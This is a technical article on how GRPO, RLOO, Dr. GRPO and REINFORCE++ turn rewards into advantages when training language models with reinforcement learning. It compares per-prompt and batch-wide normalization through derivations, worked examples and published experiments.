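# Batch-wide versus per-prompt advantage normalization in REINFORCE-style training of language models

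## How rewards become advantages: the competing formulas

In the reinforcement learning stage of language-model training, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. Most methods first convert the reward into an advantage, which the optimizer uses instead of the raw reward. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

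To turn a reward into an advantage, these methods subtract a reference value, and many then divide by a standard deviation. Researchers disagree about which answers to use when computing these statistics. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, computes both from the answers to a single prompt. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed computing both from the whole training batch. They argue that the per-prompt version is biased, overfits easy prompts and encourages reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any gain in the quality it is meant to measure.

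### From an answer to a gradient

A training step begins with a set of prompts. The current model samples one or more answers to each prompt, drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from its probabilities, so answers to the same prompt usually differ. The G answers to one prompt form a group, and all answers in the step form the batch.

For open-ended chat, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human choices between pairs of answers, which outputs one number for a whole answer. For mathematics and similar tasks, a checker is enough. The checker in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives 1 if the answer contains the correct final result and 0 otherwise. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and −1.

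Training tries to maximize the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(q,o)],$$

where $q$ is a prompt, $o$ an answer, $R$ the reward and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The parameters do not affect the score of a given answer, only how often the model produces it. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, exploits the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ to write the gradient as an average over the model's own samples:

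$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $o$ more probable. Each sampled answer contributes this direction, multiplied by its reward $R$. All the methods below replace $R$ with an advantage $A$. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a single advantage per answer applies equally to every token in it.

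Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for training on human feedback, trains an additional network, called the value network or critic, to predict the reward still to come at each point in an answer. It uses these predictions to give each token its own advantage. The critic is also a large language model. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO can require up to four models in memory at once, and argues that training from a strong pretrained model does not need PPO's extra components.

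GRPO and REINFORCE++ drop the critic but keep PPO's clipping. When an optimizer makes several updates on one batch, the model becomes different from the version that generated the answers. PPO therefore weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and drops a token from the gradient once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the desired direction. On the first update, the ratio is exactly 1, so the gradient is the same as in plain REINFORCE. The methods differ mainly in their formula for $A$.

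### What a baseline does

Suppose a reward model scores every answer between 10 and 11. With raw rewards, every sampled answer gets a strong push upward, and better answers get only a slightly stronger one. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from each reward removes the part that all the answers share.

The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer. For a given prompt, the baseline's contribution is

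$$\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b \sum_o \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one for any parameters, so the terms that the baseline $b$ adds to the gradient average to zero. The baseline can differ from prompt to prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the same derivation token by token.

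A model with one parameter shows how a baseline affects variance. The parameter is the log-odds of giving answer X rather than answer Y, and both answers currently have probability one half. The derivative of the log-probability is then +0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y. With rewards of 11 for X and 10 for Y, a sample of X contributes 5.5 to the gradient estimate and a sample of Y contributes −5. The average is 0.25, but each sample differs from that average by more than 5. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the rewards makes both samples contribute exactly 0.25, which leaves the average unchanged and reduces the variance to zero.

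Subtracting a baseline does not always reduce variance. Suppose the same model, with rewards of 1 and 0, is right 90% of the time. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate averages 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.9 leaves the average at 0.09 but raises the standard deviation to 0.24, because the rare wrong answers now produce large gradient estimates. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore call for a baseline that varies closely with the gradient estimate. The average reward is a convenient guess at such a baseline, and usually a good one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even simple averages over the batch substantially improve the learning signal.

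There are several ways to get such an average. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a moving average of all rewards so far in training, which takes little computation and gives every prompt the same baseline. ReMax, another critic-free method, generates one extra answer per prompt by always taking the most probable token, and subtracts that answer's reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language-model training, compares each answer with the mean of the other answers to the same prompt. They found it much more effective than the moving average, but it requires sampling several answers per prompt.

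GRPO uses the plain group mean, which breaks the rule about independence slightly, since an answer's own reward is part of the mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, likens this to being graded on a curve that includes your own score. The damage is small and easy to compute:

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \mu_g).$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $\mu_g$ is the plain group mean. Including an answer's own reward in the mean multiplies its advantage by (G − 1)/G. With eight answers per prompt, every advantage is one eighth smaller, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. The batch mean also includes the answer's own reward, but this shrinks the advantage far less.

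### What to subtract and what to divide by

The conversion from rewards to advantages is often called "normalization", but it involves two separate choices. Centering subtracts a reference value from the reward, and scaling divides the result by a standard deviation. The proof above covers only centering. Scaling multiplies the gradient by a factor that does not cancel. When the whole batch shares one divisor, this factor acts like a change of step size for that batch. When each prompt has its own divisor, as in GRPO, prompts whose rewards vary little gain weight relative to the rest. A group's standard deviation also depends on the reward it divides, which is why Hu and colleagues call GRPO's advantage biased.

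In the table, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are those of the whole batch. The centered rewards $r_i - \mu_g$ have standard deviation $\tilde\sigma_B$ over the whole batch.

| Method | Advantage of answer $i$ | Centers by | Scales by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | $r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$ | mean of the other answers in the group | nothing |
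| Mean-only advantage (Dr. GRPO) | $r_i - \mu_g$ | group mean | nothing |
| GRPO | $(r_i - \mu_g)/\sigma_g$ | group mean | group standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++ | $(r_i - \mu_B)/\sigma_B$ | batch mean | batch standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | $(r_i - \mu_g)/\tilde\sigma_B$ | group mean | batch standard deviation of centered rewards |

RLOO does not divide by a standard deviation. Hu and colleagues discuss it together with GRPO as though both did, but neither the RLOO formula they print nor the one in *Back to Basics* includes that step. Their criticism of per-prompt normalization therefore applies to RLOO only where it concerns centering, not scaling.

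The mean-only advantage comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which calls its method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Dr. GRPO removes two divisors from GRPO, the standard deviation in the advantage and the answer length in the loss. By the identity above, its advantage equals RLOO's up to the constant factor G/(G − 1).

REINFORCE++ is the only method in the table that works with a single answer per prompt. With G = 1, the group mean is the answer's own reward, so every centered reward is zero, but the batch mean still provides a baseline. Hu and colleagues use this to fill a batch with different prompts, one answer each. Their main equation takes the mean and standard deviation over token-level advantages, which would give longer answers more weight, while their appendix refers to all N samples in the batch. The table follows the appendix.

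The variant with a group baseline is for several answers per prompt. Hu and colleagues give the example of 1,024 answers from 256 prompts, four each. They first subtract the group mean from each reward, then subtract the batch mean of the results and divide by their standard deviation. The second subtraction changes nothing when all groups have the same size and each answer counts once, because rewards that average zero in every group also average zero over the batch. The *REINFORCE++* page in the documentation of Swift, a training library, specifies that the divisor is the standard deviation of the centered rewards, not the original rewards.

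Batch-wide scaling came from PPO practice. Hu and colleagues say it prevents instability from very large advantages, citing *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020). That study is weak support for the claim. It trained more than 250,000 agents to move simulated bodies, tested advantage normalization within each minibatch (the slice of the batch used for one update), and concluded that it "seems not to affect the performance too much".

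### One batch under each formula

Suppose a model answers three prompts eight times each, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty terms. The model gets seven answers right on the first prompt, four on the second and one on the third. The group means are 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125, and the group standard deviations are 0.331, 0.5 and 0.331. Across the batch, 12 of 24 answers are correct, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting each group's mean removes the differences in mean reward between prompts, and the batch standard deviation of the centered rewards is 0.395.

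Each cell gives the advantage of a correct answer, then that of a wrong one.

| Method | 7 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 1 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.14 / −1.00 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| Mean-only advantage | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| GRPO | +0.38 / −2.65 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| REINFORCE++ | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
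| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | +0.32 / −2.21 | +1.26 / −1.26 | +2.21 / −0.32 |

REINFORCE++ gives all correct answers the same advantage and all wrong answers the same advantage. The single correct answer to the hard prompt gets the same +1 as each of the seven correct answers to the easy prompt, even though correct answers to the hard prompt are much rarer.

GRPO gives every prompt the same sum of squared advantages. The squares of the eight advantages in each column add up to 8, whatever the success rate p (the probability that the current model answers the prompt correctly). Keeping this sum fixed requires the gap between the advantages of a correct and a wrong answer to vary. The gap is 2 on the middle prompt and about 3.02 on the other two.

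REINFORCE++ with the group baseline gives a point of reward the same weight on every prompt. Its row is the mean-only row multiplied by 2.53, so correct and wrong answers are 2.53 apart in every column. Within a single batch, RLOO, the mean-only advantage and REINFORCE++ with the group baseline therefore update the model in the same direction and differ only in step size. The factor of 2.53 changes from batch to batch, and it grows when most prompts are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Despite its name, this variant is closer to Dr. GRPO than to REINFORCE++ itself.

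In the REINFORCE++ row, the advantages of correct and wrong answers also differ by a constant 2, but they average +0.75 on the easy prompt and −0.75 on the hard one, rather than zero on each. The eight answers to the easy prompt therefore get a net push upward merely because the prompt is easy. An offset shared by all answers to a prompt is a baseline, so it doesn't change the expected gradient, but it generally adds noise in any one batch. In the example, differences between prompts make up 0.094 of the total reward variance of 0.25, and subtracting each group's mean would have removed them.

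Two small changes to the batch show what follows from this.

If the model had answered the easy prompt correctly all eight times, the rewards would all be equal, and subtracting the group mean would leave no learning signal, making this a silent group. REINFORCE++ would still give each of the eight answers an advantage of +0.92.

If we replace the easy prompt with a second hard one, also with one correct answer in eight, the batch mean falls to 0.25. Under REINFORCE++, the advantage of a correct answer to the unchanged middle prompt rises from +1 to +1.73. Its GRPO advantage stays at +1 because GRPO uses only the rewards within each group. The group-baseline variant's advantages also stay the same. It uses the rest of the batch only to measure how much rewards vary within each prompt, and that variation is the same for one correct answer in eight as for seven in eight.

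Scaling also makes the units of the reward irrelevant. If the checker gave rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the RLOO and mean-only rows would double and the other three would stay the same. The choice strongly affects plain REINFORCE with no baseline, because wrong answers contribute nothing to the update when their reward is 0 but become less likely when it is −1. In this batch, where exactly half the answers are correct, REINFORCE++ gives the same advantages as plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1.

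### Where the KL penalty goes

Many recipes add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference, and a coefficient β sets its strength. The penalty matters most with a reward model, whose scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. Using a checker largely avoids this problem, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets β to zero throughout.

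REINFORCE++ subtracts the penalty from the reward before centering and scaling. For the token at position $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, the quantity that goes into the batch statistics is

$$r - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q, o_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q, o_{<i})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. Tokens in the same answer can therefore have different advantages when β is above zero. RLOO also puts the penalty in the reward, but as one sum for the whole answer.

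GRPO computes its advantages from the reward alone and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, with a coefficient of β = 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. REINFORCE++ with group baseline does the same but uses a different estimator, half the squared log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Hu and colleagues chose it because its gradient matches that of the KL divergence they want to limit. Unlike the paper, the Swift training framework subtracts the penalty from the reward in this variant too.

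The placement of the penalty changes the effect of β. REINFORCE++ divides the reward and the penalty by the same number, so their relative weight stays as β set it. When the penalty is in the loss, normalization scales up the reward term but not the penalty. In the three-prompt batch, the group-baseline variant multiplies the reward term by 2.53 for every prompt. GRPO multiplies it by 3.02 on the easy and hard prompts and by 2 on the middle one, so the same β gives the penalty about one and a half times as much weight relative to the reward on the middle prompt as on the other two.

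## Is batch-wide normalization unbiased?

An estimate is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the quantity it estimates, so a claim that an advantage formula is biased has to specify that quantity. In their proof that GRPO's advantage estimate is biased, Hu and colleagues choose the true advantage of a single answer, which is its reward minus the expected reward for its prompt. But training depends on the gradient of the expected reward, and a formula can get every advantage wrong and still give the right gradient on average. Subtracting any baseline other than the prompt's expected reward has this effect.

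### The theorem about GRPO

Hu and colleagues consider one prompt with N answers, where N is the group size. They assume that the rewards scatter around the prompt's true expected reward θ with independent Gaussian errors:

$$r_i = \theta + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The error $\epsilon_i$ is then the true advantage of answer $i$. GRPO knows neither θ nor σ and estimates both from the group, which gives

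$$A_i = \frac{\epsilon_i - \bar\epsilon}{D}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\epsilon_j - \bar\epsilon)^2},$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average error in the group. The theorem is that $\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid \epsilon_i] \neq \epsilon_i$ for any finite N of at least 2. In other words, if we hold one answer fixed and redraw the others many times, the average of its GRPO advantage differs from its true advantage.

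The proof starts with the expected value of the numerator given $\epsilon_i$. An answer's own error has weight $1/N$ in the group average, and the other errors have mean zero, so the expected value is $\epsilon_i\,(N-1)/N$. The shrinkage comes from including the answer's own reward in the group mean.

The denominator also depends on the answer it scales. Hu and colleagues calculate

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid \epsilon_i] = \frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\epsilon_i^2.$$

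An unusual answer widens the spread of its own group, so GRPO divides its reward by a larger number. With eight answers, the expected value of $D^2$ is 0.77σ² if the answer lies exactly at the prompt's average and 1.75σ² if it lies three standard deviations away. A Taylor expansion then gives an approximation of $\mathbb{E}[1/D \mid \epsilon_i]$, and its leading term changes with $\epsilon_i$. Combining the two parts, they write

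$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid \epsilon_i] = \epsilon_i \cdot \frac{N-1}{N} \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{D}\,\Big|\,\epsilon_i\right].$$

The estimate is unbiased only if the last factor equals N/(N − 1) for every value of $\epsilon_i$. That factor varies with $\epsilon_i$, so the estimate is biased.

The combining step has a gap because D depends on the sum of the other answers' errors. Hu and colleagues drop the term that contains this sum, on the grounds that the sum is symmetric around zero and 1/D is always positive. But if answer $i$ has a high reward, the rewards in the group are closer together when the others are also high than when they are low, so the positive and negative cases do not cancel.

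The conclusion still holds, and a shorter argument also leads to it. In a group of N answers, no reward can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the group's mean. With eight answers, a GRPO advantage therefore never exceeds 2.65, the value that the single correct answer received in the three-prompt example. A Gaussian error can be any size, so a true advantage can be 3, but an average of numbers below 2.65 cannot equal 3. With two answers, GRPO gives +1 to the better one and −1 to the worse one, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100.

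### The test is too strict

The theorem is correct, but nearly every formula in use is biased by the same standard. The true advantage $\epsilon_i$ is in units of reward, and a reward divided by a standard deviation has no units. Even with the exact values of θ and σ, GRPO's advantage would be $\epsilon_i/\sigma$, which differs from $\epsilon_i$ unless σ is 1. Dividing by the batch standard deviation causes bias for the same reason. The mean-only advantage has no divisor but is still biased, because of the factor 1 − 1/N. RLOO is unbiased, since subtracting the mean of the other answers leaves exactly $\epsilon_i$ on average, yet Hu and colleagues list it among the methods that struggle to estimate advantages accurately.

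Multiplying every advantage in a batch by the same factor does no harm in training because it only changes the step size, but using different factors for different prompts changes the direction of the update and therefore the objective being optimized.

Suppose two prompts have success rates p of 0.5 and 0.9, and a separate parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer, controls each rate. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to each parameter is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the first prompt and 0.09 for the second. Batch-wide normalization divides both gradients by the same number, so their ratio stays at 2.8 to 1. Per-prompt normalization divides each by the standard deviation of its own prompt's rewards, which gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and 0.09/0.3 = 0.3, a ratio of 1.7 to 1.

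This distortion has little to do with the theorem. The problem in the theorem comes from estimating θ and σ from a handful of answers, and it shrinks as the group grows. The figures of 0.5 and 0.3, by contrast, assume infinitely many answers per prompt. Sampling thousands of answers to each prompt would remove almost all of the estimation error in GRPO's advantages, but the update would still favor some prompts over others.

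### From one prompt to a batch

Hu and colleagues move from the theorem to their method in two sentences. They observe that as N grows, the denominator approaches the constant σ and the bias in the numerator vanishes. A batch is usually much larger than a group, so they normalize over the batch.

The limit describes more and more answers to the same prompt, whereas a batch is large because it contains many prompts, each with its own expected reward. If $\theta_q$ is the expected reward for prompt $q$ and $\bar\theta$ the average over prompts, the REINFORCE++ advantage in a very large batch approaches

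$$\frac{\epsilon_i + (\theta_q - \bar\theta)}{\sigma_B},$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of all rewards. The offset $\theta_q - \bar\theta$ stays the same however large the batch becomes. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time and the batch average is 50%. A correct answer then has a true advantage of 0.05, but REINFORCE++ assigns it 0.5 before scaling. Judged by the criterion that Hu and colleagues apply to GRPO, their own method is biased too.

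The variant with a group baseline has no such offset. Its numerator has a factor of 1 − 1/G regardless of the number of prompts in the batch, but this only shortens the step.

A weaker claim does survive, and it concerns the gradient. Let $\hat g$ be the batch average of each centered reward times its $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and let $D_B$ be the shared standard deviation. On the first update from a batch, before any clipping, the expected step is

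$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\hat g}{D_B}\right] = \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{D_B}\right] + \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\hat g, \frac{1}{D_B}\right).$$

The first term points along the true gradient. The covariance can point elsewhere, because batches whose rewards happen to vary less get slightly more weight. With N independent prompts in the batch, $\hat g$ and $D_B$ each fluctuate by order 1/√N, so their covariance is of order 1/N. This error is usually minor with several hundred prompts. GRPO has a similar covariance inside each group of perhaps four or eight answers, and adding prompts to the batch does not average it away.

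The *REINFORCE++* paper's claims about bias have changed between versions. The abstract of the second version makes no claim about bias. Early on, Hu and colleagues granted that a per-prompt baseline gives a relatively accurate advantage for each training prompt. They objected to it because a model that learns the top-scoring answer to each training prompt too well may do worse elsewhere, since the test prompts are different and the reward is an imperfect stand-in for quality. By the eighth version they called the batch-wide estimate "unbiased", and in the version of late 2025, "effectively unbiased".

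The later wording is reasonable if it refers to the gradient's direction under a shared divisor, but wrong if it refers to the advantages of individual answers under plain REINFORCE++. A version of the paper that already contained the theorem describes the method's contributions as practical refinements and states that it "does not offer foundational theoretical innovations".

### The price of a batch-mean baseline

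Like any baseline, the offset $\theta_q - \bar\theta$ affects only the noise in the gradient. For a reward of 0 or 1, a success rate p and a baseline b, the average squared advantage before scaling is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2.$$

With p = 0.95 and b = 0.5, the expected squared advantage is 0.0475 + 0.2025 = 0.25. With the prompt's own expected reward as the baseline, it is 0.0475. If the gradient's variance is proportional to the squared advantage, REINFORCE++ needs about five times as many answers to this prompt to estimate the gradient equally precisely.

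In practice, nobody knows a prompt's exact success rate. RLOO estimates it from the other answers in the group, which multiplies the expected squared advantage by G/(G − 1). The table compares the baselines for a batch with a mean reward of 0.5 and groups of eight answers.

| Success rate p | Exact expected reward | Mean of the other seven answers | Batch mean of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
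| 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.250 |

The batch mean is a slightly better baseline for prompts whose success rate is near the batch average, because it is computed from far more answers and so has less random error. The mean reward of the other answers in the group is a better baseline when the prompt's success rate is below about 32% or above 68%.

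Over a whole batch, the variance added by centering with the batch mean depends on how much the prompts differ in difficulty. If every prompt has a success rate near 50%, it adds almost none. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, differences between prompts account for a third of the average squared advantage. If half the prompts have a success rate of 95% and the other half 5%, those differences account for 81%.

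REINFORCE++ with group baseline avoids most of this problem, because subtracting the group mean removes the differences in difficulty. Some chance error remains because each mean is taken over few answers. For the same total number of answers, sampling four per prompt also covers only a quarter as many prompts as sampling one. The choice of prompts adds noise to the gradient, and this noise increases when fewer prompts are covered.

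The comparison of squared advantages also assumes that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ has about the same length for correct and wrong answers. The one-parameter model, in which subtracting the mean reward could increase the noise, violates this assumption badly. At a success rate of 95%, its gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 0.098 with the batch mean of 0.5 as the baseline, and 0.196 with the prompt's own mean of 0.95, so the batch mean is the better choice in that case. The model gives its single correct answer a probability of 95%, so sampling that answer barely moves the parameter. A language model can usually write a correct solution in many ways, each improbable, which makes the squared advantage a more plausible guide to the noise, though measuring the gradient noise directly would be better evidence.

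### Convergence once clipping applies

The argument so far covers only the first update from a batch. On later updates the model has changed, and PPO-style clipping cuts off some of the gradient. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, February 2026), from a different team at Alibaba, studies this case. It proposes a training method for agents that work over several turns, and proves that a convergence guarantee holds when dividing by the batch standard deviation but not when dividing by the group standard deviation.

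The proof uses Mirror Learning, a general framework for this kind of algorithm. Each update picks the model behavior that maximizes the expected advantage minus a "drift", a penalty for moving away from the old behavior. The drift must never be negative, and its value and slope must both be zero at the old behavior. Under these conditions, the expected reward never falls with any update and converges to the best achievable value. PPO's clipped objective fits the framework when the advantages are exact, and the drift is then the gain that clipping removes.

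Per-prompt normalization divides each advantage by a standard deviation δ that depends on the prompt. Hu, Fu and colleagues write the resulting objective as the unscaled expected advantage minus a drift. To guarantee that the drift is never negative, δ must be at least 1 for positive advantages and at most 1 for negative ones, so the guarantee holds in general only if δ is exactly 1. They argue that a batch-wide divisor avoids this problem because multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant does not move its maximum.

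The guarantee rests on strong assumptions: a whole answer is one action, the group mean equals the true expected reward (which needs infinitely many answers), and each update finds the exact maximum over all possible behaviors. Under these assumptions, the argument for the batch divisor also works for GRPO's. If the model can choose its behavior on each prompt independently, the objective is a sum of separate problems, one per prompt. Multiplying one of them by a positive constant does not move its maximum, so GRPO's scaling leaves the solution unchanged. The two divisors can lead to different solutions when prompts share parameters, as they do in any language model, because improving one prompt's answers may then worsen another's. But then an update cannot maximize each prompt's objective separately, which the guarantee requires. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer batch-wide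 scaling. The change of gradient direction in the two-prompt example is a stronger reason.

*SeeUPO* also treats subtracting the batch mean as harmless, but this is true only when the advantages already average zero, as its group-centered advantages do. Clipping depends on an advantage's sign. It limits how far a positive advantage can raise an answer's probability (by 20%, for example) and how far a negative one can lower it.

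Plain REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch mean rather than the prompt mean, which can change the sign of an answer's advantage. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to an easy prompt 0.8 and 0.9, in a batch with a mean of 0.5. Both get positive advantages, although the weaker one is below average for its prompt. By the baseline proof, this does not affect the expected first update, but on later updates clipping limits how far the weaker answer's probability can rise, when it should limit how far it can fall. This problem does not occur with rewards of 0 and 1, because the batch mean lies between them, so correct answers always get positive advantages and wrong ones negative.

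Hu, Fu and colleagues list REINFORCE++ with group baseline, alongside GRPO, among the methods that have no convergence guarantee. They object that these methods use the group mean as the baseline for every token, although it estimates the expected reward only at the start of an answer. Later in the answer, the expected reward may be higher or lower, depending on how the answer is going. This error in the baseline depends only on the text so far, so it doesn't bias the plain REINFORCE gradient. With clipping, however, the error may affect which updates are clipped if it changes the sign of a token's advantage.

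Their numerical example has a good action with a true advantage of 2 and a bad one with −5, and the error adds 10 to both. From the resulting values of 12 and 5, they infer that the update makes the bad action up to 20% more likely and so lowers the expected reward. They overlook that the two probabilities sum to one. True advantages average zero under the old policy, so the good action must have had a probability of 5/7. Maximizing the clipped objective with the shifted advantages raises that probability to 6/7 and lowers the bad action's to 1/7, which increases the expected reward. The example shows that the proof of convergence no longer applies, but not whether training gets worse.

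*SeeUPO* includes an experiment that tests the effect of the divisor alone. Hu, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on two benchmarks that require calling software tools over several turns. They varied only the normalization, comparing three versions that all subtracted the group mean first. The scores are success rates in percent, averaged over four attempts.

| Normalization after subtracting the group mean | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
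|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| Group standard deviation | 62.4 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| Batch standard deviation | 63.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 |

Dividing by the per-prompt or the batch standard deviation gave nearly equal results, even though only the batch version keeps the guarantee. Leaving out the divisor lowered the average score by almost 14 points, mostly because of AppWorld. In theory, using no divisor has the same maximum as using the batch standard deviation, so the two should behave alike. But training takes a limited number of steps and does not find an exact maximum, so the size of the advantages can matter. Their size also affects the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. A retuned learning rate might have closed some of the gap, so the table is better evidence about scaling under one set of hyperparameters than about bias.

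### A separate bias in mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, found a distortion that is independent of the divisor. They analyzed the mean-only advantage with rewards of 0 and 1, and looked only at mixed groups, which have at least one correct and one wrong answer. Only mixed groups change the model, because the others give no gradient.

In mixed groups, the average group mean lies closer to one half than the true success rate does. For a hard prompt it is too high, which makes the advantages too low on average. For an easy prompt it is too low and the advantages are too high. With a success rate p below one half, the average error has size

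$$\frac{p(1-p)^G - (1-p)\,p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G},$$

and the error for an easy prompt follows by swapping p and 1 − p.

If a prompt has a success rate of 5% and is sampled in groups of eight, about 66% of groups contain no correct answer and drop out. Mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, have means of at least 0.125, and their average mean is 0.149. The advantages in these groups are therefore too low by 0.099 on average. At a success rate of 40% the error is only 0.006, so the bias matters mainly for very hard and very easy prompts. When the success rate is below 1/G, where G is the group size, the mean of every mixed group is higher than the success rate, because at least one of its G answers is correct.

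Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts receive too little credit and that wrong answers to easy prompts are penalized too little. In this example, the average advantage of a correct answer in a mixed group is 0.83, while its true advantage is 0.95. Nearly all of that gap comes from the factor of 7/8, which applies equally to every prompt. A group with at least one correct answer to such a hard prompt is almost certain to be mixed, so counting only mixed groups barely changes the average advantage of a correct answer. The effect is larger for wrong answers, which receive −0.145 on average in mixed groups, compared with a true advantage of −0.05.

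These errors cancel over all groups. In a silent group with no correct answers, each answer has a true advantage of −0.05 but receives zero, an error of +0.05. Weighting +0.05 by 66% and −0.099 by 34% gives zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate has no average error if one does not select mixed groups. The expected gradient therefore has the right direction when the average includes the zeros from silent groups.

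Discarding silent groups does not by itself change that direction. If a training system replaces them with groups from newly drawn prompts, the average update grows, but each prompt keeps its relative influence. A hard prompt seldom has a mixed group but gives large updates when it does, and these two effects offset each other. They no longer do if the system keeps resampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, because very hard and very easy prompts then count more than they do in the expected reward.

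Changing the divisor does not remove the error in mixed groups. Yang and colleagues prove that the error persists after division by the group standard deviation. A batch-wide divisor scales every centered reward by the same factor, so REINFORCE++ with group baseline has the same error. Plain REINFORCE++ avoids it because it doesn't use group means, but its baseline is noisier.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues keep a running estimate of the model's overall success rate and use it to give harder prompts more weight and easier ones less. They report that this improved GRPO and several of its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The average over all groups already has the right direction, so this reweighting moves training away from the plain expected reward. The gains suggest that emphasizing hard prompts can help, but this is different from correcting a biased gradient.

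## Which prompts per-prompt scaling favors

In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduced the term "question-level difficulty bias" for the uneven weighting that per-prompt scaling causes. Questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong gain weight because their rewards have a small standard deviation.

The experiment in the same paper does not isolate the effect of per-prompt scaling. It compares one GRPO run with one Dr. GRPO run, both training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Under Dr. GRPO, answers stopped getting longer, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by answer length, which gives each token of a long wrong answer a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. That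 change alone could explain the shorter answers.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) removes the two divisors one after the other, in 80-step runs with a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With both removed, accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% on two random seeds, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. These differences are about as large as the spread between seeds. Removing only the length divisor did not beat standard GRPO on both seeds. The early evidence that the divisors do harm is therefore weak.

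### The update from a single group

For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how the divisor affects a prompt's update. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. The group mean is $\mu = k/G$ and the group standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

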